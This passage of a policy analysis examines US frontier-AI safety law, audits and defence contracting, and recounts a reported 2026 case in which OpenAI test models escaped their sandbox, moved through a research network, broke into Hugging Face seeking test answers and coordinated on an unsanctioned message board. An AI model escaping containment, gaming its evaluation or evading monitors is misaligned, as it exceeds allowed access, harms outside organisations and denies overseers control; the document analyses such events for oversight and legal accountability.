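If the company had instead promised the safeguards for any model that took over a named range in at least 3 of 12 runs, the attorney general could prove the breach from the test records. The law therefore gives developers a reason to keep their plans vague.

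The company could also raise its threshold before releasing the model. The California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12* requires it to publish a materially changed plan, with a justification, within 30 days. It doesn't need the state's approval, and the new plan can be weaker than the old one. Anthropic reworded the CB-2 threshold in its voluntary policy only weeks before deciding that Mythos 5 did not reach it. SB 53 would allow the same change in a legally binding plan.

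A new plan wouldn't excuse an earlier breach, but it is unclear which plan applies during the 30 days a company has to publish a change. If a company changes its plan on 1 March, releases a model on 2 March and publishes the change on 30 March, the attorney general could argue that the old plan applied to the release, since the law requires a company to comply with the plan it publishes. Legislators could remove the doubt by making a weaker plan take effect only 30 days after publication.

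In February 2026, weeks after SB 53 took effect, a watchdog group alleged that OpenAI had broken the law by releasing its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI was "confident in our compliance" and that a violation could cost it millions of dollars. The law caps fines at $1 million per violation, so a total that high would require several violations, and it would still be small for OpenAI.

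### What the false-statement rule catches

Both laws also forbid developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how they manage it. For large developers, the ban also covers statements about whether they follow their plans. A statement is exempt only if it was both made in good faith and reasonable in the circumstances, so a developer that believed its statement but never checked the facts isn't protected.

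The rule works best against specific claims. If a company says its biology filters screen every conversation but knows that contractors bypass them, its own records can prove the statement false. The rule would also apply to a company that reported 29 failed attacks on a test network but left out a thirtieth that succeeded, because the omission makes the report misleading.

The rule is much weaker against vague claims such as "We take extensive precautions," which are hard to prove false. It also would not catch a developer that honestly reported a low score after using the ordinary elicitation methods of the time, even if better methods later showed that the model was dangerous. A false claim about a danger such as a model breaking into one company's servers might fall outside the rule because the harm is too small to count as catastrophic.

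### The break-in at Hugging Face

An incident in July 2026 tested these limits. OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack with their cyber filters off. It had confined them to a sandbox whose only route to the outside was an internal service for downloading software libraries. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that the models found a previously unknown flaw in that service, moved between machines in OpenAI's research network and reached one with internet access. They then broke into Hugging Face using stolen credentials and other methods. Hugging Face's investigation found that they had accessed five customer datasets.

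OpenAI said the models had reasoned that Hugging Face might hold the answers to their test. METR, which investigated independently, concluded in August that the models' main motive seemed to be learning how OpenAI scored the test. METR also found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board, and that about 700 had joined the attack. The message board may matter more to a court than the motive, because it suggests that closer monitoring could have revealed the problem earlier.

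KQED reports that SB 53 did not require OpenAI to tell the state about the break-in. A loss of control counts as a critical safety incident only if it kills or injures someone, and the damage was far below the catastrophic level. The one other category that might apply is for a model that deceives its developer to defeat controls or monitoring. That category excludes evaluations "designed to elicit this behavior". KQED says the exclusion covers OpenAI's evaluation, but OpenAI was testing hacking, not deception. California could therefore argue that the category applied if the agents had deceived OpenAI's monitors. It would also have to show that the deception materially increased catastrophic risk, which is much harder to prove.

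Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, still considers it strong but says the work isn't finished. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*, reports that OpenAI itself asked the state in August to require monitoring for serious incidents during training and evaluation, as well as stronger security throughout development. A simpler improvement would be to make developers report any unauthorised entry by their models into another organisation's systems, even if nobody is hurt. Hugging Face or a regulator could recognise such an event without knowing any test score.

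### California's suit against OpenAI

In August, 15 state attorneys general told OpenAI to preserve its records of the break-in, according to MLex's *US state AGs tell OpenAI to preserve materials related to Hugging Face* (2026). California began its own investigation in September and sued on 16 November. The title page of the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's Unfair Competition Law and its public-nuisance law, both much older than SB 53.

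California's Unfair Competition Law forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. The state's Attorney General alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it tested experimental models under strict control and constant oversight, but broke its own policies and missed signs in the preceding weeks that agents had escaped. Like SB 53's false-statement rule, this claim compares what a company said with what it did, but it doesn't depend on a danger of 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage.

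The public-nuisance claim concerns conduct that interferes with rights shared by a community or a large number of people. OpenAI could argue that a break-in at one company is a private harm. The state answers that the danger continues and extends to anyone with an internet-connected computer. It cites attacks on other targets, including a foreign government's health database, and OpenAI's admission that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that, according to the complaint, OpenAI had publicly disclosed only 27 of these incidents.

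California is asking a judge to order OpenAI to stop the alleged practices and remove the danger. It also wants the company to repay improperly obtained money, give up any profits from the practices, and pay a penalty of $2,500 for each violation by each of the two defendants, the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC. The total penalty depends on what the court counts as a violation. It would be $400,000 if the court counted the 80 incidents once for each defendant, and up to $5 billion if it instead counted a million customers who saw a misleading promise. The court's orders could matter more than the money, since they could set specific requirements for sandboxes and monitoring that no statute contains.

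*California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) quotes OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri, who said the suit appeared to single out the company over a challenge that every major AI lab had identified. He said OpenAI had published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and created a framework for identifying agents that depart from its instructions or goals. He also said it would keep working with the attorney general on industry-wide standards.

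The complaint about being singled out has some merit. When OpenAI disclosed the break-in, only it and Anthropic had publicly reported containment failures, and a company that hid similar events would have been less likely to be sued. But this is mainly a reason to make reporting mandatory. Each company also has more reason to guard against a danger that the whole industry shares.

### Test results as evidence of foreseeable harm

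The California Attorney General calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI chose to test models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment. Capability evaluations could help prove that an attack was foreseeable. In a negligence case, the person suing must show that the defendant owed them a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care, and caused their loss. Foreseeability affects whether there was a duty and how much care was reasonable.

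The American judge Learned Hand argued in 1947 for a well-known test of reasonable care, under which a defendant is negligent if it fails to take a precaution whose burden is less than the probability of harm multiplied by its size (B < P × L). Suppose a developer runs 50 hacking evaluations a year, each with a 1% chance of an escape that would cost outsiders $20 million. The expected loss is $10 million a year. A better sandbox that halves the chance of escape would prevent $5 million of that, so a developer that refused to spend $2 million on it would be negligent by this test.

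A capability score gives only part of the probability of an escape, because it can show that a model is able to escape but not how often it will try. Records of earlier escapes are better evidence of how often it will try, and OpenAI had some. KQED reports that a different pre-release model had left its sandbox and posted to GitHub, which OpenAI disclosed the day before it announced its role in the Hugging Face attack. A court would need to establish which warnings OpenAI had before July, because an accident looks more predictable after it has happened.

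Lawyers distinguish what a defendant knew (actual knowledge) from what a careful defendant would have known (constructive knowledge). McGuireWoods (2025) reports that a suit over ChatGPT's effects on a user relies on both, and describes such claims as untested. Florida's suit against OpenAI over harm to ChatGPT users alleges that the company ignored internal and external safety warnings. Its ten claims include two for negligence, two for product liability and one for public nuisance, according to The Next Web's *Florida becomes the first state to sue OpenAI, naming Altman personally*.

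A defendant's knowledge can be just as important in a public-nuisance case. In *People v. ConAgra* (2017), a California appeals court held former lead paint makers liable for promoting the paint for use inside homes while knowing the danger. An internal report that a model could break out of a sandbox might similarly help show that a developer knew of a danger. But courts differ on how far nuisance law extends, and in 2021 Oklahoma's supreme court refused to apply it to opioid marketing.

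Using test results in this way could discourage testing, because a developer that doesn't look for a danger creates no record of it. Constructive knowledge limits this advantage, since a court can ask what a careful developer would have tested. New York's law leaves a developer's other legal duties in place, so following a weak plan would not protect the developer from a negligence claim.

### Regulating companies or models

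Both states use a compute threshold to identify frontier models and a revenue threshold to determine which developers must have a plan. New York originally used compute to define large developers as well, but the amendments replaced that test with one based on revenue.

The argument for regulating companies is that many of the dangers come from how a developer works, whatever the model. OpenAI had not released all the models that attacked Hugging Face, and better monitoring or a stronger sandbox might have stopped them. A rule that applied only at release would have come too late. Duties to guard weights and control internal use also remain useful when a new model replaces the old one a few months later. A revenue threshold, like a training compute threshold, doesn't depend on a test score.

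Revenue is a poor measure of danger, however. A start-up could spend billions of dollars of investors' money on training a powerful model before it sells anything. A developer whose revenue jumps from $100 million to $2 billion in one year doesn't count as large until the following year. The California Legislature accepted that smaller companies' models may pose significant catastrophic risk in future, and that this may require further legislation. A threshold based on spending on research and computing would identify such a start-up sooner, though an accountant would have to decide which costs count.

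Another objection is that regulation protects the biggest companies from competition. Darren Kimura, who runs the AI control company AI Squared, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that OpenAI's proposed requirements could create a "moat" if they eventually applied to more companies, because smaller developers would struggle to pay for the staff and monitoring. OpenAI made a similar argument in 2025, when it opposed stricter state rules. The $500 million threshold largely avoids this problem for now. Lowering it to cover dangerous start-ups would strengthen the objection, so legislators would do better to extend a few basic duties to smaller developers, such as incident reporting and protection of model weights, than to require the whole plan.

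Nor do company rules remove the need for capability tests, which show when ordinary security is no longer enough.

### Liability and insurance in place of standards

Some of these difficulties would disappear if governments made developers pay for the harm they cause and let them choose their own precautions. Legislators would not have to pick or update a benchmark. Developers usually know more about their models than regulators do, and they would have a reason to go beyond any minimum. Courts can also award damages for harm that a safety plan left out because nobody had thought of it.

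Insurance could bring some of the benefit before anyone is hurt. An insurer that expected to pay for escapes would charge more for a weak sandbox and might refuse to cover a developer without live monitoring. It would also have its own money at stake when it judged test results, unlike an evaluator whose fee doesn't depend on being right.

Both approaches work best for frequent, moderate losses that people can trace to a cause. Hugging Face could trace its intruder with OpenAI's help, but the victim of a criminal who used an AI model might never learn which model it was, or even that the criminal used one. Both approaches also work less well for very large losses, because a company can't pay more than it has. If a developer worth $100 billion risks causing $500 billion of damage, it bears at most a fifth of the cost and has too little reason to prevent the damage.

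Insurers face the same problem on a larger scale. They have few past claims on which to base prices, and a single dangerous model could harm thousands of their customers at once. In November four advocacy groups sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX under California's Unfair Competition Law. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) cites a warning in Anthropic's share-offering documents that the entire insurance industry may be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident. The warning is plausible for a pandemic or an attack on a national power grid, though companies have reason to list every conceivable risk in such documents because investors can sue over omissions.

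The American nuclear industry deals with this by combining compulsory insurance, a shared fund and a legal limit on liability. A regulator also licenses reactors, because money paid after a disaster can't undo it. Liability and insurance for AI are similarly better suited to supporting standards than to replacing them. They can put a price on ordinary break-ins like the one at Hugging Face, but protecting model weights and guarding against biological weapons need binding requirements before any harm occurs.

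## Outside auditors under the White House Accord and the FRONTIER Act

California and New York require developers to follow the safety plans they write, but neither state requires an outsider to check that they do. Two federal initiatives from 2026 would add that check. Six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary pledge, on 29 September. ("Super intelligence" is President Trump's term for AI.) The FRONTIER Act, a House bill, would make outside audits compulsory.

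### The Accord's four layers

The signatories are Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI, which the White House listed in December as SpaceX. Microsoft and Amazon are not among them. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of control that each company should set up:

1. Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, including cyber, biological and chemical risks, and keep it from hacking other systems.
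2. An internal team checks that the controls work as intended and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from everyone involved and makes sure that the company acts on them.

None of these layers has a pass mark, and the Accord creates no legal duty, though Trump called it "morally binding". Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reports that he also praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing" and that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed the pact but called it only "a start". According to the Accord's text, it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law.

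The Accord originally had no deadlines. On 3 December the companies agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026 and to have minimum internal standards for their controls by 31 January 2027. They must also form the internal team and announce a timetable for technical controls by the end of December. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* quotes the White House as saying that each company "will aim" to have its board committee review compliance by the end of January. But Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

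The order of these dates is awkward because a company can hire its auditor a month before it has written the standards the auditor will apply. In that month, the auditor could find out which controls exist but not yet judge whether they meet the standards. The company's board committee could then review compliance on the day the standards take effect, without an audit report.

The government can still put pressure on the companies. Its task force, the Super Intelligence Force, adopted its charter on 15 October and has 120 days, until about 12 February, to decide how the government should handle AI. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that the task force's leaders warned that late notification and inadequate corrective action "will not be tolerated". The task force is building a system for companies to report incidents, but its first meeting did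 not discuss any new rules. The June export controls on Anthropic's models show that the government can act on such a warning. However, nobody has said what would happen after a bad audit or a missed deadline.

### What an audit needs

An audit needs criteria, access, independence, competence and a clear form of opinion. If a developer claims that its biology filters screen every conversation, an auditor can use that claim as a criterion and look for exceptions. "Appropriate safeguards" is a usable criterion only if someone has defined what is appropriate.

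The auditor then needs access to a complete log of conversations. If an auditor drew 59 conversations at random from that log and the filters had screened all of them, the auditor could say with 95% confidence that the filters screened at least 95% of conversations. Anthropic's filters failed to screen contractors' conversations for eleven months, and an auditor given only customers' conversations would have missed this no matter how many they sampled.

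An evaluator from a different company may still not be independent. If it helped design the filters, it would be checking its own work, and if it hopes to sell the developer other services, it has a reason to be lenient. The work also requires people who understand how models behave and people who know how to test a company's controls, and it is hard to find both in one firm.

Financial auditors use different forms of opinion to show how much they are vouching for. When they give reasonable assurance, they state that the accounts are sound. When they give limited assurance, they say only that they noticed nothing wrong. They can also give an adverse opinion, or decline to give any opinion if they could not see enough evidence. A report on AI controls should make the same distinctions and state which models, risks and dates it covers. Otherwise a buyer might read a narrow finding about one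 filter as approval of the whole model.

Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, criticises the Accord for not defining who may conduct an assessment, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two companies could therefore keep the same promise with audits of very different quality. Desai runs Schellman, which sells AI assurance and would probably gain business from rules that favoured accredited assessors. *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), a Federal News Network commentary tagged with the audit firm A-LIGN, openly acknowledges auditors' commercial interest, arguing that a credible market protects auditors who work carefully "from being undercut by those who don't".

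The argument for entry requirements for auditors is sound. A thorough audit costs more than a superficial one, and if customers cannot tell them apart, the developer has little reason to pay for the better one. But the auditors making this argument also benefit from rules that keep out competitors, so governments should not let existing firms write the requirements alone.

### Four levels of assurance

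A common scale would help readers tell a thorough audit from a superficial one. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). The levels measure how much confidence an audit's findings deserve, not how safe the company is, so an audit with a high AAL could still be damning.

| Level | What the auditor relies on | What the auditor can conclude | Status |
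|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Mainly information from the company | Mostly the properties of a particular system | Best current practice; proposed baseline for frontier AI |
| AAL-2 | More non-public information and less of the company's word | How the company manages its risks more broadly | Near-term goal for the leading companies |
| AAL-3 | The full range of relevant systems and processes, with fewer assumptions | How the company manages its risks, with little taken on trust | Not yet feasible |
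| AAL-4 | Evidence that does not depend on the company's honesty | That the company has not deceived the auditor in any way that matters | Not yet feasible |

An AAL-1 auditor might test the public product and correctly report that its biology filters work. An AAL-2 auditor who could also interview staff and inspect internal records would be more likely to find the contractors' unfiltered route. Only an AAL-4 auditor could rule out that the company had deliberately hidden such a route.

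Brundage and colleagues want auditors to examine whole companies, because a model can cause harm before its release and risk also depends on computer security and how managers make decisions. They want auditors to have access to model internals, training processes, the allocation of computing power and governance records, with more access when an audit is meant to provide more assurance. A company could protect its secrets by showing some material to only part of the audit team, on company premises. Several of the paper's contributors work for organisations that test or certify AI, so they too have a stake in the growth of auditing.

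Brundage and colleagues warn that a correct audit finding can become misleading within days or weeks, and propose that findings lapse automatically when their main assumptions no longer hold. Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5.5 within three weeks of each other in September 2026. An annual audit could assess how the company makes release decisions, but each new model would need its own check. The Accord does not specify an assurance level, so an AAL-1 audit of one product might satisfy it.

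### Two kinds of audit in the FRONTIER Act

The FRONTIER Act grew out of the Great American AI Act, a draft that Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Trahan released in June 2026. According to Cybersecurity Dive, the draft covered developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue and would have had CAISI certify their auditors. In July they introduced the part on frontier developers as a separate bill. The *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) sorts developers into three tiers, and developers in each tier must also meet the duties of the tiers below.

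| Tier | Who belongs to it | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Anyone who has trained, or begun training, a model with more than 10^26 operations | Publish a report on each new model; report critical safety incidents |
| Large | Those with revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over 36 months | Publish and follow a safety framework; have an outside audit every year |
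| Very large | Those with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in such spending over 36 months | Retain a government-licensed verifier, which reports at least every six months |

The spending test would cover some start-ups that California's revenue threshold misses. A company that spent $3 billion on AI and earned $60 million over three years would count as large, but a company with no revenue would not, whatever it spent. The bill lets officials raise the thresholds but not lower them, even if developers learned to train equally dangerous models with less computing power.

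Each year, a third party audits a large developer and reports whether it has "substantially complied" with its own framework. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee must not depend on the result. The auditor must have demonstrated competence but does not need a licence. The developer must give the auditor access to the necessary records, staff and systems, though it may forbid copying and limit note-taking. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted report within 30 days.

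On its own, this audit would have the same weakness as the state laws, because a company can easily comply with a vague plan. The bill partly addresses this by requiring a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security to set minimum requirements for the plans within 180 days. Those requirements would give auditors something firm to check if they were specific, but not if they merely repeated the headings in the bill.

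The licensed verifiers, called independent verification organizations, have the harder job of judging whether a very large developer's protections are good enough. An applicant for a licence must propose its own benchmarks and methods, and the Under Secretary must find every part of the plan adequate. The verifier sends each report to the government and the developer at the same time, which makes it harder for the developer to have unfavourable findings softened. The report must describe any material limit on the verifier's access.

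The bill does not mention CAISI, which would have licensed the verifiers under the June draft. The Under Secretary could still use CAISI's expertise, since both belong to the Commerce Department. But the bill gives the licensing decision to an official whom the Commerce Secretary appoints, rather than to a centre that specialises in measurement.

### A weak test of "acceptable" risk

The verifier has to decide whether a developer achieves "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". The bill defines this as enough mitigation for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk. A model that offers $50 billion in benefits and has a 1% chance of causing $1 trillion in damage would pass, because its expected loss is $10 billion.

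Suppose that a $100 million safeguard would halve the chance of disaster. It would prevent an expected loss of $5 billion, fifty times its cost, but the definition does not require it because the benefits already outweigh the risk. Under Learned Hand's test of reasonable care, a developer that refused to buy the safeguard would be negligent. The definition also lets a developer justify more danger to the public by pointing to larger benefits for its customers. A better definition would limit the total risk and require every precaution that costs less than the harm it is expected to prevent.

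Verifiers would also struggle to estimate the probabilities, because capability tests do not show how often criminals will try to misuse a model or how much damage they will do. Two competent verifiers could therefore reach opposite conclusions about the same model. The bill lets the Under Secretary set minimum requirements for assessments, and these could include shared assumptions about attackers and damage.

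### Penalties and emergency orders

A company would owe up to $1 million for each breach of its audit or reporting duties, with every day counting as a separate violation. A company that refused its auditor access for 90 days could owe $90 million. The US Attorney General could sue, as could state attorneys general who opt in.

The penalties are less clear when a company cooperates with its verifier but ignores the advice. Within 14 days of a report, a very large developer must explain what it has done or plans to do about each recommendation. The verifier then has a week to say whether the response is enough, and its opinion goes to the Under Secretary. The bill lists penalties for failing to report these steps, but not for leaving the problem uncorrected. The Under Secretary's regulations might fill this gap, since they must cover when corrective action is mandatory.

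The bill allows emergency orders in the most serious cases. A verifier that finds an imminent catastrophic risk must refer it to the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours. The Secretary could then suspend a model's development, release or internal use for up to 45 days, and afterwards for renewable periods of up to 90 days. Disobeying an order would cost up to $10 million a day, and wilful violators could go to prison for up to ten years.

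This is the closest the bill comes to linking a capability test directly to a legal restriction. If the Secretary has published methods relevant to the danger, officials would have to apply them before making the finding required for a final order. The Commerce Department could, for example, publish a procedure for running a cyber range while keeping the range itself secret. The developer could ask for a hearing, at which the Secretary would have to produce adequate evidence. An emergency order would be the only way for federal officials to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk, so they could no longer use export controls for that purpose.

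### Who chooses and pays the auditor

Neither scheme stops a developer from choosing and paying its own auditor, which may then check the developer against standards the developer wrote. This is dangerous because the auditor can lose a lot of income by objecting. Arthur Andersen, for example, earned about $25 million in 2000 for auditing Enron, an American energy company that collapsed the next year, and another $27 million for consulting and other work for the company.

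The pressure could be even stronger in AI because auditors would have so few clients. Only six companies signed the Accord, and an auditor that specialised in frontier developers might depend on one or two of them for most of its income. Under the FRONTIER Act, a very large developer could also pick the licensed verifier with the least demanding methods.

The bill partly guards against this. A verifier would lose its licence if models it had verified turned out to have inadequate protections, unless it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate remedy that the developer failed to carry out. Verifiers would therefore have good reason to put their doubts in writing. But the bill also shields them from almost all lawsuits over catastrophes. Victims could sue only for death or serious injury, and would need clear and convincing evidence of wilful misconduct. Some limit on liability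 makes sense, since no small audit firm could pay for a catastrophe. Immunity that covers even gross negligence goes too far, because losing a licence may be a small punishment for a firm whose main client has just caused a disaster.

Brundage and colleagues propose standard terms of engagement to stop companies from shopping for favourable auditors, and waiting periods for people who move between developers and auditors. They also want an "auditor of auditors" modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which Congress created after Enron's collapse. The new body could revoke an audit firm's accreditation, and the government would approve the body's standards.

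The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) goes further and proposes taking the choice of auditor away from the developer. A federal clearinghouse would accredit auditors, collect fees from the industry and assign an auditor to each job. The federation proposes private auditors under government oversight because it thinks government agencies are losing the independence to do such technical work themselves, partly as a result of recent Supreme Court decisions.

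Evidence from pollution auditing supports the idea. The economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan ran a two-year experiment with factory auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat. Factories in the comparison group chose and paid their auditors as usual. For the others, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had some readings checked. These auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution limit, and the factories they audited then polluted less.

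The experiment changed several things at once, so it does not show how much of the improvement came from assignment alone. Pollution is also easier to check than AI safety, because a second inspector can take another reading from the same chimney. Random checks would work better for the parts of an AI audit that someone can repeat, such as a cyber range test or a search of filter logs, than for a judgement about whether a company's plan is adequate.

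The clearinghouse has its own weakness. Companies would opt in to the fees, so a developer that expected a bad report could stay out. Congress could fix this by combining the two proposals, with the FRONTIER Act making the fees compulsory and the Under Secretary assigning the verifiers. The bill already charges large developers a fee to cover the cost of registering them.

### The case for flexible standards

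Developers have reasons to resist detailed audit rules. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reports industry complaints about the June draft's "aggressive auditing regime" and data-sharing requirements. Test methods change within months, so an auditor with a fixed checklist might make a company spend money on an obsolete test. Any auditor with access to a company's secrets could also leak them. And Google can afford an expensive audit more easily than a smaller rival can. The Accord avoids fixed rules by having its signatories meet regularly to develop standards.

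Some supporters of auditing share part of this concern. Brundage and colleagues fear that audits could become a "checkbox exercise", and want auditors to choose their own methods within a standard process. The FRONTIER Act also lets verifiers choose benchmarks, subject to approval, and applies its heaviest duties only to the biggest spenders.

These objections justify keeping test methods flexible, but they don't apply to rules about auditors. A ban on auditing one's own work and a duty to report limits on access would not become outdated when a new model appears. The Accord's signatories could adopt both in January without waiting for better science. They could also agree on a date for the first reports.

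### Federal pre-emption and the bill's prospects

The FRONTIER Act would add to state law but also replace parts of it. States could no longer set their own transparency, outside audit or incident reporting requirements for developers related to catastrophic risk. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) names California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as targets. States would keep their general laws, so California's suit against OpenAI for unfair competition and public nuisance could probably continue.

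The case for pre-emption is that companies would follow one national standard instead of several slightly different ones. OpenAI made a similar proposal in June. According to the Institute for Security and Technology (2026), the company wanted Congress to write the state laws into federal law, override the states and strengthen CAISI.

The federal rules would be stronger in some ways than those they replaced. Losing control of a model would count as a critical safety incident even if nobody was hurt, so OpenAI would probably have had to report the Hugging Face break-in within 72 hours. But the rules on false statements would be narrower than California's. They apply only to particular documents, so they would not cover a misleading claim about safety in a blog post. The bill forbids developers from making statements they know to be inaccurate or misleading in the reports that accompany new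 models. It also penalises false information in a large developer's registration, and material misrepresentations or omissions when a very large developer tells the government how it has responded to its verifier.

The timing could also leave a gap. The bill does not delay pre-emption, but it gives large developers a year to publish their frameworks and arrange their first audits. During that year, California might be unable to enforce its planning requirement, and no federal requirement would apply yet. Congress could avoid this by keeping the state laws in force until the federal duties begin.

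An earlier attempt at pre-emption failed when the Senate voted 99–1 to remove a moratorium on state AI laws from a larger package, according to eWeek's *AI Regulation Preemption Bill Could Reshape Enterprise Compliance*. The FRONTIER Act has a better chance of attracting support because it would replace state duties with federal ones.

The bill has progressed slowly. The last action listed in LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) is its referral to two House committees on 23 July. Democrats won both houses of Congress in November and take control in January 2027. If the bill has not passed by then, it will lapse and have to be reintroduced. A Democratic majority may be more willing to regulate developers but less willing to override California's and New York's laws. Any new version would also need President Trump's signature, or a two-thirds vote in both houses to override his veto.

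## Security requirements in Pentagon contracts

Even without a licensing law, the US government can write a security standard into its contracts and refuse to buy from companies that don't meet it. The Defense Department buys enough AI for this to matter. In 2025 it announced contracts worth up to $200 million each with four frontier developers, according to *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight* (Vincent, 2026). In May 2026 it made agreements with eight technology companies to use their AI on classified networks.

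### How a buyer enforces a standard

Before awarding a contract, a buyer can require a security certificate and reject any bidder without one. During the contract, it can withhold payment until the supplier corrects a fault. If the fault is serious, the buyer can end the contract, and the government can also bar the company from new federal contracts, usually for up to three years.

Under the False Claims Act, a company that knowingly makes a false claim for government money owes three times the government's loss, plus a penalty for each claim. "Knowingly" includes reckless disregard for the truth, so a company can't protect itself by not checking. Employees can sue on the government's behalf and keep a share of the money recovered, which gives them a reason to report violations.

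A case the Justice Department settled in March 2025 shows how a self-reported security score can have legal force. Defense contractors had to grade themselves against a list of 110 security requirements, on a scale from −203 to 110. The contractor MORSE reported a score of 104. An outside consultant later told the company that its score was −142, but MORSE did not correct the figure until almost a year later, after it had received a subpoena. It paid $4.6 million to settle. The government had a published scoring rule, the reported score and the date the company learned the score was wrong, and it did not need to show that anyone had stolen data.

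The government can weaken such a case by continuing to pay a supplier that it knows is breaking a requirement. In *Universal Health Services v. Escobar* (2016), the Supreme Court held that a false statement must be material to the government's decision to pay, and continued payment despite a known violation is strong evidence that the requirement was not material.

### The certification for defense contractors

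The department's main model is the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC). The department created it because, for years, many contractors had promised to follow security rules but had not done so. It began adding CMMC requirements to contracts on 10 November 2025 and is phasing them in over three years. If a contract requires a CMMC level, officials cannot award it to a company without a current status at that level.

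| Level | Information it protects | Requirements | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Basic contract information | 15 | The company, every year |
| 2 | Sensitive but unclassified information | 110, from a NIST standard | The company or an accredited assessor, depending on the contract, every three years |
| 3 | The same, where advanced attackers are likelier | 24 more, from a second NIST standard | The government, every three years |

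A senior company official must also affirm each year that the company still complies. At Level 2, a company that scores at least 88 out of 110 can receive conditional status if its remaining gaps are minor, but it must close them within 180 days. Main contractors must pass the requirements on to subcontractors that handle the protected information.

CMMC has most of what an enforceable standard needs, but it was not designed for AI. It protects information that the government shares with a contractor or that the contractor produces for the government. The weights of a commercial model usually belong to the developer, so a company could have a valid certificate for the network that holds its Pentagon documents while guarding its weights poorly on another network. CMMC also exempts contracts that are only for standard off-the-shelf products. It mostly checks whether a company has certain controls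 in place, which is weaker evidence of security than testing whether a skilled attacker can get past them.

### The AI provisions of the 2026 defense act

Congress addressed the gap around model weights in the defense authorization act for fiscal 2026, which became law on 18 December 2025. Section 1512 requires the Pentagon to have a security and governance policy for all the AI it uses. The Congressional Research Service (2026) lists counterfeit parts, data poisoning (corrupting the material a model learns from), jailbreaks and unauthorised access among the risks the policy must address. GovWin's *Which AI Provisions Made it into the Final FY 2026 NDAA?* gives the deadline as 180 days, or 16 June 2026.

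U.S. Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025) applies to any AI system that the Pentagon acquires and to its components, including the source code, model weights, training data and the software that evaluates the model's trustworthiness. It covers every company that develops, deploys, stores or hosts such a system under an agreement with the Pentagon. Ferraro, in *CMMC for AI*, calls the section "an important first".

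The Secretary of Defense must write a security framework that covers insider and supply chain risks, tampering, theft or accidental exposure, continuous monitoring, and incident reporting. As far as possible, the framework should extend existing schemes such as CMMC. The Secretary must then amend the department's purchasing regulations, "or take other similar action", to make suppliers follow it. Once a contract includes this requirement, the ordinary remedies for breach apply.

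The framework must give priority to the most capable AI systems that hackers are likely to want. Its strictest tier must provide protection similar to that of national security systems, the government computers used for purposes such as intelligence and military command. Anthropic has not promised comparable protection for a model that reaches its upper biological weapons threshold. Developers often use the same weights for military and civilian customers, so securing them for the Pentagon would also protect everyone else from someone stealing them.

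But the act gives the Secretary broad discretion. He must weigh the security benefits against the drawbacks of slowing AI development, and tailor the requirements narrowly to each supplier's work. The definition of a supplier does not mention subcontractors, so a developer that sells its model to the Pentagon through a cloud company might escape the requirements unless the regulations cover it.

Section 1513 sets no deadline for the framework or the contract rule, only for a progress update to Congress, which was also due by 16 June. The department's progress since then is unclear. In October, Senator Kirsten Gillibrand still described the department as moving towards deploying powerful AI "without commonsense guardrails in place".

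### What the 2027 bill would add

The next year's bill has the competing aims of security and speed. The June committee version of the U.S. House of Representatives' *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) included a programme for reporting AI incidents and vulnerabilities, a vulnerability disclosure policy for federal contractors, and a ban on using AI from certain companies, but also a framework for deploying AI models rapidly.

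Another section would limit the contract clauses that the department can apply to commercial products. *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA* (Field, 2026) describes the House as the chamber more favourable to industry on contracting. Such a limit makes sense for office furniture and helps small companies that cannot afford a large legal department. But it could work against section 1513, because frontier AI models are also commercial products. The House also proposed a team to clear a backlog of changes to the purchasing regulations, which suggests that even an agreed AI clause could take a long time to be added.

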